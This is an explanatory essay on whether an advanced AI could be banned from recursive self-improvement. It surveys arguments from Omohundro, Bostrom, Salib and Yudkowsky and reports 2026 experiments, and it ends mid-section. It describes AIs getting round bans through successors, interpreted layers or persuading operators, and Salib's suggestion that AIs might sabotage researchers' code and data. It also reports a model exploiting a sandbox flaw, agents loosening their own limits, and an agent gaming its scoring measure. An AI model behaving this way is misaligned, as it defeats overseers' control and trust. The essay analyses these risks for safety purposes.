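# Could we simply forbid an advanced AI from upgrading or modifying itself?

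## What would be forbidden, and to whom

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each improvement to an artificial intelligence (AI) makes that AI, or the next one it builds, better at producing further improvements. Many accounts of how AI could escape human control involve such a loop, and people new to them often ask why we don't simply forbid an advanced AI to upgrade itself. The proposal seems to rule out only one kind of act, without requiring anyone to give up AI or work out how to instil good values in a machine.

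The worry goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives an argument that this process would repeat. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design something more intelligent than the best machine people could design. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its product.

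Chalmers's conclusion that superintelligence will follow holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. A ban is a deliberate attempt to create a defeater, and Chalmers grants that nothing internal to AI rules out defeaters. So Good's argument does not by itself show that a ban must fail.

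Not everyone believes in the intelligence explosion, either. *Is recursive self-improvement possible?*, a page on the AI risk question-and-answer site AISafety.info, lists the AI researcher François Chollet and the writer Ted Chiang among the doubters. Chiang compares AIs to compilers, programs that can help build better versions of themselves, but only up to a point. The page argues that self-improvement need not continue for long to matter, because even a modest gain could make a system too capable for people to control. The question became more practical in mid-2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread rapidly on social media after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which describes how much of the company's development work its own model, Claude, now does.

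### Three bans under one name

"Forbid" can mean at least three things here, depending on who receives the order.

The rule could apply to the AI itself. Developers could write it into the AI's instructions or train the AI to be averse to modifying itself. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues for a rule like this, partly because AI systems may manage to coordinate on restraint where people seem likely to fail. *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, sets the more demanding goal of an AI with no incentive to improve itself, since an AI that kept the incentive might search for ways around a simple block.

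Engineers could instead leave the AI's inclinations alone and take away its means of modifying itself, by making its files read-only, cutting its internet connection, or withholding the computers it would need for training. Chalmers would call a locked file a situational defeater, and an aversion to self-modification a motivational defeater.

A legislature could instead regulate the developers, by prohibiting certain projects or requiring a licence for them. Such a law would place no obligation on the AI itself. A company could break it while its AI followed every instruction, and an AI could modify itself without permission even if its developer complied with the law.

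These bans fail in different ways, and evidence against one is often not evidence against another. But they all need a description of the forbidden act, which is hard to write.

### A ladder of self-modification

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a current AI agent as a model plus a scaffold. The model is a neural network, whose weights (the numbers set during training) determine how it responds. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model, which supplies instructions, memory, tools and control logic. Self-modification is any change the system makes to either part, and self-improvement is self-modification that makes the system more capable. A program can modify itself without improving. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, as summarised in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), gives the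 example of polymorphic viruses, which alter their own code without getting better at anything.

In the mildest case, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a better one, a routine that the Self-Refine method established in 2023. This hardly looks like a change to the system, and nothing carries over after the session ends. But it can improve results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites work in which using computing power for revision and search helped more than using the same amount for a larger model. A ban on this would also rule out models that reason before they answer.

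Memory goes a step further. Suppose a coding assistant discovers that a project's tests fail unless a certain database is running, and records this in a notes file that it will read next time. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes local improvement, which ends with the episode, from persistent adaptation, which carries over, as this note does. The assistant has altered its own workings and improved. Without such notes, it would repeat the mistake in each new session, and its user would have to explain the project again.

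An agent can also modify itself without changing its weights, by editing its own instructions and tools. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents propose changes to their own code, test the results, and keep the successful variants in an archive from which later rounds start. They cannot change the procedure that generates the proposals, which people wrote by hand. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can rewrite that procedure too. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) warns against treating frozen weights as sufficient evidence that what a system can do is fixed. A ban on such changes is difficult because people buy coding agents to write and run new code. The same paper gives the example of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, whose standard agent can write itself a diagnostic tool during a run.

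The drafters of a ban would also have to decide whether it covers changes to a model's weights that come from training on its own output. In a method called STaR, a model writes out worked solutions to problems, the training software keeps those that reach the right answer, and the model trains on them. It is unclear whether this counts as the model changing itself, since the model produces the data but its developers' software makes the update. Alexey Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, writes that definitions of self-improving AI typically leave out learning, and adds that learning and reprogramming are much alike for neural networks. A ban that covered STaR would prohibit a common way of training models, while exempting it would let a model keep influencing its weights through whatever it writes.

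An AI can also train a separate successor without modifying itself. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests this by giving an agent a raw language model to turn into a useful one. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a small raw model's weighted average score across seven tasks from 4.5% to 36.5%, while the version tuned by the small model's own developers scored 44.8%. On function calling, which is getting a model to operate other software, the agent's version scored 93.5% and the developers' version 84%. The trained model was small and far less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so this is not yet a loop in which each AI builds a better one. But the training required no change to GPT-5.6 Sol's own code or weights. Banning this kind of training would harm people such as the owners of a firm that has no machine-learning staff and wants a small model to sort its invoices.

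The top rung is automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Anthropic gave a group of Claude-based agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Still, AI systems did this research, and a ban on the top rung with no exceptions would stop it even though its subject was how to keep AI under supervision. The ban might also stop more routine work, such as the two hours Claude spent finding the debugging flag that was crashing tens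 of thousands of training jobs.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design proposal without experiments, ranks a similar list by risk, with revised answers at the low end, changes to weights near the top, and changes to the improvement procedure highest. The ordering seems plausible, but the list leaves out training another system, which is strange if the worry rests on Good's argument.

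### Who decides that a change is an improvement

The ladder sorts changes by which part of the AI changes. Chen and colleagues also sort them by who validates the improvement, which may matter more for a ban.

The survey's "what" axis has four categories. A system may improve its behaviour in deployment (393 papers), its weights through a training phase (340), its evaluator (318), or the research process itself (139). The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The evaluator scores candidate changes and may be a test suite, a proof checker or another model, for example. The "who" axis has three arrangements: a person reviews every change; an automatic signal scores changes while people audit outcomes and control deployment; or the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly everything in the survey uses the second arrangement. How much human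 review should exempt a project from a legal ban is a separate dispute.

The survey's central distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, so that no fixed standard remains. Chen and colleagues regard the first as ordinary industrial practice. They see the safety stakes in the second, above all when a system rewrites its own definition of "better" without anyone checking. That suggests a narrower ban than one on all self-modification, under which the AI could change anything except the test it has to pass.

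The suggestion's weakness is that "bounded" describes the test used to measure improvement and sets no particular limit on the result. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trained against itself under the fixed rules of chess and within hours played better than any human. Chess is narrow, though, and a fixed test of general ability is much harder to build. The survey also acknowledges that it can miss the most advanced work, because it draws on public papers and that work happens inside companies that choose what to publish.

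Turchin's older classification is less tidy than the survey's but includes things the survey's leaves out. It runs from hardware through learning, code and goals to acquiring money and other resources, multiplying the number of AIs, and finally whole organisations that improve themselves. An AI that rents a thousand more computers can do more than before without editing a line of its code. Turchin counts around 30 sublevels and supposes that each yields only a doubling. If the gains multiply, the total is 2³⁰, about a billionfold, without any recursion. That number is unreliable, because the doublings are guesses and the evidence that gains multiply is a chess result about adding processors and making them faster. But even if the number is wrong, a ban on rewriting code would not cover most of this list.

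### Which self?

Self-improvement can mean machines designing other machines, as in Good's argument, and doesn't require a program to edit its own source code. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state explicitly in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the improvement loop can run through AI agents, human staff, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

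Turchin goes further and argues that a program cannot rewrite itself, since it may crash if it overwrites the lines it is executing. It has to edit a copy and run that instead, which creates a "parent" and a "child". This is too strong as a claim about all software, since self-modifying programs have existed for decades, but it fits neural networks fairly well. New weights are normally saved as a new file, which a person or program loads in place of the old one. On that view, the only difference between upgrading an AI and building its successor is whether the old file stays in use.

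*From AI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes several routes for the self-improvement loop. AI can improve the design of AI systems, produce training data for the next generation, or produce knowledge that later systems look up. Many AIs can also divide the labour and reinvest what they save. According to the report, weak, partly human-run loops are arguably already at work, for instance in automated searches for better network designs and in AI-assisted chip design.

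In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Salvaggio argues that no single thing improves. Instead, automated signals stand in for human judgment on particular tasks, and a closed loop of them tends towards repetition, like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker. Salvaggio is disputing forecasts of an intelligence explosion, and relies on a study in which AI agents did badly at open-ended research, but the question is just as much a problem for a ban. If the thing that improves is a company, with its staff, models and data centres, then an order addressed to "the AI" covers only one part of it. More simply, a model that trains its replacement and is then retired by its makers has not improved itself in any ordinary sense.

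Whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover anything that exists today depends on how the term is defined. Anthropic reserves it for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet". The definition in AISafety.info's *What is recursive self-improvement?* requires only a feedback loop that makes a system better at further self-improvement, and experimental systems such as the one in *Hyperagents* at least attempt that.

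### Too narrow, or too broad

A rule that no AI may alter its own code or weights would forbid the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code. It would still allow an agent to train a new model or to design its own replacement from scratch, which is the case Good described. Forbidding an AI to build another AI would help, but it is unclear whether a model has built anything when its written reasoning becomes training data for the next model.

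A broader rule would forbid an AI from doing anything that makes it, or any later AI, more capable. This would cover building a successor, but also writing a note about a database or repairing crashing training jobs. On a strict reading, it would stop the AI from learning anything at all, even a fact picked up in conversation, because an AI that has learned something behaves differently afterwards.

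*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) has a test that falls between these, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. This is probably the best short criterion available. It excludes a remembered birthday and covers an agent that rewrites its own improvement procedure. But it would also cover the coding assistant's note if the note read "run the tests before proposing a change to your tools", because every later change to those tools would come from a different procedure. It also allows a single large upgrade that leaves the procedure alone, and if AISafety.info is right about modest gains, one upgrade could be enough.

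## The view that a capable AI would get round the rule

The best-known objection to such a rule, even with an agreed definition, is that almost any AI with a goal would still have a reason to improve itself, and a capable one would be good at finding ways round the rule. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008, and in a short talk at the same conference, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

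Omohundro's example is a robot that plays chess. Like any goal-directed system, it picks the actions it expects to serve its goal best, and these could include changing its own software or hardware. Most actions help only once, but a better learning algorithm would help in every later game, so the robot has a strong reason to adopt one. The same reasoning would apply to a system that designs drugs or routes parcels. Omohundro does expect the robot to study its own workings closely before changing them, because an edit that accidentally changed its goal would also affect everything it did afterwards.

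Locking an AI out of its own code doesn't remove its reason for wanting to change that code, so Omohundro argues that "it will treat any barriers as problems to solve". It might look for a flaw in the software that enforces the lock, or persuade a human operator to make the change.

Designers could instead build the robot to feel a kind of revulsion at editing its own code. Omohundro thinks the robot would then look for other ways to get the same benefits, since it could still use them. It could build an improved successor, hand the difficult computations to external assistants, or hire an outside agency. It could also add an interpreted layer, a program that runs on top of the original code and that the robot can rewrite without changing that code. Current agents that rewrite their scaffolding while their weights stay frozen already do something close to this, though with their developers'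 permission.

Suppose an agent has 100 tasks and cares only about how many it completes. It would complete 50 as it is and 90 if it were improved. Its designers add a penalty worth 60 tasks for editing itself. Editing is now worth 90 − 60 = 30, which is less than the 50 it gets by leaving itself alone, so it declines. But it could also build an improved assistant to do the work, which carries no penalty and reduces the total by 5 tasks. That is worth 90 − 5 = 85, so it builds the assistant.

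The designers could extend the penalty to assistants, which would cut the value of that option to 25. The agent would then consider the next option. Any route to 90 completed tasks is better than doing nothing if its deductions total less than 40, so the ban holds only if the designers raise the deductions for every such route to at least 40, including routes they have not thought of.

People who work on AI alignment call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. AISafety.info's *Can we list the ways a task could go disastrously wrong* gives it as the main reason a list of forbidden outcomes won't make a powerful AI safe, particularly when the AI is smarter than whoever wrote the list. The page also says that a long list of hard-coded prohibitions makes a serious bug more likely because there is more code. This point is weaker and hardly applies to rules that developers write in ordinary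 language or train into the AI.

A common illustration is an AI told to cure cancer without killing anybody. If it may reprogram itself, it can delete the rule. If its designers forbid self-modification, it can install a copy of itself elsewhere without the rule. It might also release a deadly virus and reason that the virus did the killing. A stricter rule against causing any death might forbid the cure, because a million people saved would probably include a future murderer. The virus example is dated, since current language models understand that releasing one counts as killing. But an AI can understand a rule without caring about its purpose, and Omohundro's argument assumes only that the AI doesn't care.

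The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more guarded version of the claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, so he expects many kinds of intelligent agent to adopt cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal, one they pursue because it helps with their other goals. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns for instrumental reasons, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

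Bostrom also describes agents that would not try to enhance themselves. Enhancement takes time, effort and computing power, and may not be worth it. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. In the example above, improvement would lose its appeal if it meant giving up more than 40 tasks, or if the agent could already complete 90 by asking somebody. Bostrom is confident only about an extreme case, in which an agent would value enhancement very highly because it has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence and so shape the future as it prefers.

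More recent statements of the argument often leave out these qualifications. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, says, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

### What the argument assumes

The agent in the example is a maximiser, so it values every extra task. If it were satisfied with 50, it would have no reason to build the assistant. A modest target may not be enough, though. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and keeps acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32. It would do this only if the checking used up nothing it cared about, so even a small penalty for further effort might stop it.

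The agent also has a long horizon, with all 100 tasks still ahead of it. If it had only ten left, it would complete five as it is and nine with the assistant. But getting the assistant uses up the equivalent of five tasks, which would leave a net gain of only four, so the agent would do better without it. An AI that cares only about finishing its present job has much less to gain from a lasting improvement than Omohundro's robot.

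This view depends most on the assumption that the AI treats the rule as an obstacle to its goal. *What is the difference between "a rule" and "what it wants"?*, an online forum discussion, includes the objection that a limit can be part of the goal. If the goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible with a fixed amount of energy, the AI has no reason to override the energy limit, however intelligent it is, because breaking the limit would mean failing at the goal. This seems right, but it works because an energy limit applies to every method that uses energy, whereas a revulsion to editing code applies to only one method. In the worked example, the agent already cared about the penalty and built the assistant anyway.

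A limit inside the goal has to cover the result that people are worried about, which brings back the problem of defining that result. The alternative is an AI that shares the purpose of the rule. Such an AI would see that building an improved assistant defeats the purpose just as surely as editing itself, and would not look for loopholes. According to Arbital, depending on a safety measure that the AI wants to defeat is a design error. Avoiding this is much of the appeal of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct or limit it without working around them.

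Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* defines the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for an AI without the drive to improve itself. He is more pessimistic in the talk, where he calls it "a hopeless task" to try to keep these systems from improving themselves. His argument better supports the paper's milder claim. It shows that blocking one route to self-improvement will probably fail against a capable maximiser, but it leaves open whether people can build a capable AI that isn't a maximiser.

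### Would an AI fear its own upgrade?

Omohundro's robot studies itself before making changes because a change might damage its goal. The legal scholar Peter Salib takes this worry much further in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People fear advanced AI because it may have goals that conflict with theirs and be better at achieving them. An AI considering creating a more capable version of itself faces the same danger. Salib's argument requires only that the AI acts as if it had reasons, not that it feels fear.

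Salib argues that an AI might fail to pass on its goals even if it trained a successor with the formula that scored it in training, because it may not have learned to pursue what the formula rewards. For example, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might succeed by bending metal and come to value bending metal for its own sake. A successor trained with the same formula may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would score better on the formula, but the first AI would see it as a rival for the world's metal.

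Researchers have observed this kind of mistaken learning in small systems. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI received rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training, there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was sensible. The researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

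In the worked example, suppose a successor with the wrong goal completes none of the tasks the original agent cares about. If the goal has a probability *p* of surviving, the expected value of improvement is 90*p*, which exceeds the present 50 only when *p* is more than 50/90, or about 56%. An agent less confident than that should not modify itself, even if no rule forbids it.

Salib thinks an AI's behaviour will depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising that an improved version might have different goals, and aligning that version with its own goals. If it recognises the danger first, it will wait until it knows how to align an improved version. If it can improve itself first, it will start, then stop when it recognises the danger. If it has already solved alignment by then, it will have no reason to stop.

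Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger of self-improvement before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can solve alignment. Among humans, most people understand the danger well enough to follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, few can advance the state of the art in machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people a chance to solve alignment first.

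Progress since 2024 has shown no sign of such a plateau. This doesn't clearly refute the argument, because people have been driving the progress, and Salib allows that they might continue regardless. But it makes the argument less reassuring, since an AI's reluctance to improve itself would not prevent its developers from improving it.

The economist Joshua Gans reached a related conclusion earlier, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). In his model, stronger agents can take everything that weaker ones own. A paperclip-making AI with no power of its own could switch on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI would become stronger and keep all the resources, so the first would make no paperclips. The first AI therefore leaves the second switched off.

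Gans gets this result by assuming that an AI can improve only by employing other AIs with specialised goals of their own. If an AI can instead rewrite itself and keep its original goal, the danger returns, and Gans leaves open whether an AI could do this. Salib calls the assumptions contestable and tries to do without them. The model also supports a ban less than it first appears to, because the paperclip AI avoids seizing power but still improves its technology by switching on research AIs, which can't take its resources.

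Salib posted a version of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, where readers pointed out that many upgrades carry little risk to an AI's goals. Faster processors and more memory don't change the program. An AI could also make copies of itself that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib agreed that a modest increase in speed is unlikely to change an AI's goals, and suggested that the argument covers only improvements that might. Salib also expects the safer upgrades to produce smaller gains. In the full paper, Salib notes that an AI might need to build a semiconductor factory to get much faster hardware, which people could notice.

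That is a large concession, because an AI can rent computers without building a factory, and a series of safe upgrades could make it much more capable before it had to risk changing its goals. One reader suggested that it could also keep backups and undo any change that went wrong. Salib has a good answer to this last point, which is that a successor with different goals would not want to be undone.

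Another objection is that simple goals should be easier to pass on than complicated ones. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might fairly easily check that its successor shares that goal, while an AI with something like human values would have much more to get right. If so, fear of building a misaligned successor would restrain the AIs people have least reason to worry about and do little to restrain the dangerous ones. But it is uncertain how much a goal's simplicity helps. In Salib's example, the goal looked simple, and the problem came from what the AI had actually learned.

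An AI may also be careless about the risks. People are building more capable AI despite the risks they describe, and an AI might likewise improve itself despite the risks, or without considering them. Among many AIs, the first to improve themselves may well be those that care least about keeping their goals. Even a cautious AI may have reason to take the risk. Suppose the agent in the example has a 50% chance of being scrapped before it starts work if it doesn't improve itself. Staying as it is would then be worth 25, and the threshold would fall from 56% to about 28%.

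Salib's argument also implies that AIs that feared more capable AIs would have reason to stop people from building them. Salib suggests that they might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or damage their hardware, and presents this as a way in which AIs might save people from themselves. This should worry anyone hoping to rely on the argument, because the AIs would be sabotaging their developers even while keeping to the ban on self-improvement.

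### What current systems do

Most of this debate is reasoning about imagined agents. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro's arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and try to put them in mathematical form. A formal model can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but experiments are needed to test whether real systems meet them.

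There is good evidence that current systems can do some of the work of training and improving a model. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could in its current environment. From that single prompt, it trained a small one from scratch. When Conitzer asked it to improve the model, it tried and evaluated several changes, apparently with some success. The new model was still poor, and far weaker than the AI that built it. Because the AI was following a user's requests, the demonstration is evidence that it can do this work when asked, but no evidence about whether it wants to. The AI also showed no sign of the fear Salib describes, but such a small model was no threat to it.

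There is also some evidence that AI systems will cross barriers that keep them from completing a task. Anthropic reports that an outside partner testing its model Claude Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) to read files outside it. The company's own monitoring found overstepping in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic describes these cases as attempts to finish the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, found that agents able to change their own settings often loosened their restrictions while carrying out ordinary requests. They too attribute this to the agents complying with requests rather than acting on their own initiative.

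These results give some support to Omohundro's claim that a goal-directed system treats a barrier as a problem to solve. They don't support the earlier step in his argument, that the system will try to improve itself whatever its goal. No published experiment seems to have tested that step directly. A direct test would forbid a capable model to improve itself, give it an unrelated long-term goal and a way round the ban, and check whether it improved itself anyway.

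The closest experiment to such a test is in Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026). Stroganov gave six models from four companies tools for rewriting their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted the change or said it had finished. In 18 of the 54 runs, Stroganov told the model that it had no assigned goal and could do whatever it liked with the tools, including stopping immediately. The models still wrote 134 new prompts for themselves in those runs.

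Whether a model stopped depended more on the model than on what Stroganov asked it to do. The two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o declared itself finished in only 11% of its runs, and in one run that Stroganov extended by hand, it was still elaborating its prompt at round 101. Grok-4 stopped when it had no goal or when its task was to make itself happier, but not when its task was to make itself better.

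This variation is hard to reconcile with a strong, universal drive in current models, but Omohundro's claim is about sufficiently powerful systems, and the newest of these models dated from late 2025. A model also has much less to gain from a new system prompt than from new weights, and the new prompts may not have made these models any more capable. Stroganov gave the models the tools and started them running, and no rule forbade using the tools, so the models had no rule to get round.

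## The view that an AI can be built not to improve itself

Omohundro's argument leaves open whether people could build a powerful AI that never starts improving itself. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one such design a known-algorithm non-self-improving agent, or KANSI. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that doesn't extensively modify itself. Its advantage over other systems might come from its size. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that works out how to build nanotechnology by running algorithms like those of deep learning on Google's or Amazon's computers, while its builders continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve.

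Such a system is attractive because safety work on it stays valid. Suppose engineers notice that a certain pattern of activity appears inside an AI whenever it plans to deceive someone, and they attach an alarm to that pattern. The alarm should keep working as long as the AI thinks in the same way. If the AI redesigns itself, its plans may take some other form, and the engineers have to start again on a system they understand less well. Yudkowsky expects a KANSI design to greatly simplify several safety problems, including reflective stability (whether an AI would keep its goals and safeguards if it could rewrite them) and finding which parts of the AI's internal picture of the world stand for the things people care about.

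An AI built not to improve itself loses whatever capability it could have gained by doing so. Yudkowsky says nobody knows how large that loss is, or whether a KANSI system could be the first to reach some decisive level of ability. This is one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, did not restrict its research to such designs. The loss has probably grown since he wrote, because AI models now help to develop their successors, and a developer who applied the idea strictly would have to do without that help.

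Current AI also fits the "known-algorithm" half of the name badly. Engineers understand the procedure that trains a neural network, but much less about what the trained network does. Yudkowsky was willing to count ordinary training as compatible with KANSI, but he assumed the AI's internal representations would be transparent enough for people to monitor its thoughts. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the forecaster Jared Leibowich says "we see that [AI] works, but we don't know how it works". Freezing such a model would help by keeping earlier test results relevant to it, but nobody would understand it any better.

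### The calculator

Yudkowsky also warns that intending to build an AI that doesn't improve itself is not enough. He gives the example of people, who can't modify their own brain functions. They didn't always think the way they wanted to, so they made calculators out of the materials around them and did arithmetic differently.

An AI with read-only code could still extend its abilities with tools, as people do with calculators. It might write a small program for a kind of calculation it does badly, then a larger one that helps it plan. Eventually most of its thinking could happen in programs that its builders neither wrote nor studied, while its original code remained unchanged. These programs would resemble the interpreted layer that Omohundro's robot might add to itself, but the AI could write them just to do its work better, without resenting the restriction or even noticing it.

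According to Yudkowsky, the pressure on an AI to modify itself comes from the difference between how it thinks and how it would prefer to think. If the difference is large, people would have to supervise the AI constantly, and might still miss some modifications. Supervision would be particularly hard with a coding agent, which writes programs all day for its users.

This leads Yudkowsky to corrigibility. A corrigible AI would leave a limit in place even when it saw an easy way round, so its supervisors would not have to recognise every possible calculator in advance. But relying on corrigibility takes away some of KANSI's appeal, since part of the point of the design was to make reflective stability a much simpler problem. Yudkowsky concludes that researchers probably have to study reflective stability anyway, if only to build an AI that is fairly content with the way it already thinks.

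### Separating the AI from its code

One proposal from an online forum is to prevent self-modification through the AI's architecture. The AI would have a part that answers questions, a store of beliefs, and a part that chooses between options. The designers would make sure the choosing part never receives an option that involves changing the AI's code, or changing its beliefs in unapproved ways. The AI could still write code, which would be stored with its beliefs like any other idea, but it could never decide to replace part of itself with that code. Researchers could also query the beliefs directly, without giving the AI a chance to choose its answer.

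The proposal compares such an AI to a web page, which can run calculations inside a browser but can't rewrite the browser. This is a fair reply to the claim that any AI able to write code can also modify itself, but it doesn't answer the objection that the AI could write a new program somewhere else. Even if the AI couldn't install that program itself, it might persuade people to do so, as some web pages do with software.

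An option such as "send this file to the following address" doesn't mention the AI's code, but it could lead to a new AI, depending on what the file contains and what the recipient does with it. The designers would therefore need to predict the effects of each option, not just check which files it touches. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the underlying difficulty. Traditional models of rational action treat an agent as separate from its environment and acting on it from outside, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on. The proposal's author accepted that an AI loose on the internet could upload new code to another computer, but assumed that people would make the AI safe before releasing it. On that assumption, the proposed separation protects the AI's original code, and something else has to make the AI safe.

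### Is self-modification a special problem?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to KANSI in the comments on Yudkowsky's page. He sees no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems designing and building AI. He argues that people already use powerful software to develop AI, that the software will get better, and that at some point human involvement will stop helping. Doing without self-modification would then mean using less efficient methods, which would require developers to coordinate against competitive pressure.

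Christiano's main claim is that if people have this year's AI systems under control, using those systems to help design next year's does not make next year's significantly harder to control. If this year's systems instead start designing new AIs that nobody asked for, people have already failed at the original problem of controlling this year's systems. Christiano grants that self-modification would matter more if progress were extremely fast, because a small failure inside one project could then produce a rival AI powerful enough to threaten the project before anyone reacted.

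Yudkowsky answered that AI systems would help with capability far more than with alignment. He thinks alignment is generally the harder task, and expected AI-designed algorithms to help with it "not at all". He cites two precedents. Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, improved itself somewhat but left Lenat to deal with all the problems of control. Natural selection produced human intelligence without making humans share its "goal". On this view, KANSI would be useful if advanced AI became possible at a time when a large, well-funded organisation could give up AI-designed improvements and still keep up with a smaller, less careful one.

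Christiano conceded part of this. Researchers can test whether a new AI design performs better, but they may have to ask a person whether it is better aligned, and human judgment could become slow and expensive compared with everything else. That would be a reason for people to concentrate on alignment while AI systems do other work, but it would not mean that AI systems contribute nothing. He also agreed that keeping the same designs for longer would make control somewhat easier, but he saw this as an ordinary trade of efficiency for safety.

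In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found training methods that reduced each of ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, on public benchmarks. The methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

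So "not at all" looks wrong, at least for failures a benchmark can measure. But Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most about work that is hard to score, and these experiments provide less evidence about that. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes the Claude agents' work on weak models supervising stronger ones, acknowledges that this problem had an unusually clear measure of success and that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capabilities research. Even there, the agents tried to game the measure. On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, told the strong model to choose it, and skipped the weak supervisor. Anthropic's researchers caught and disqualified the entry.

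Christiano's view would gain support if fixes designed with the help of one generation of AI kept working in the next, even against failures that nobody had a benchmark for, without taking more human effort each time. Yudkowsky's would gain support if capability research kept speeding up while AI-designed alignment methods that did well on their benchmarks failed in the successor. The results so far are mixed. The August methods carried over to larger models, but Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents' method for weak supervisors did not carry over to a production model.

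Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers expect automated AI research to make AI harder to understand and control, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software.

### A gate for changes

Developers could forbid only some changes by letting an AI propose changes to itself and installing a gate, a check that accepts or rejects each one. Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted this would work in his interview with Creighton (2019), *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*. He thought that reliably blocking even one kind of modification would require an understanding of self-improvement so deep that it would probably be enough to solve the whole problem. Two papers from 2026 describe the difficulty more precisely.

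Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, treat an agent as a program *p* and a proposed replacement as another program *q*. They write *J*(*p*) for how good *p* really is, which may be impossible to compute. The gate is a procedure *V* that always finishes, with *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 if it accepts the change and 0 if it rejects it. They want it to have two properties:

- **Soundness:** if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, then *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). The gate accepts only improvements.
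- **Completeness:** if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), then *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1. The gate misses no improvement.

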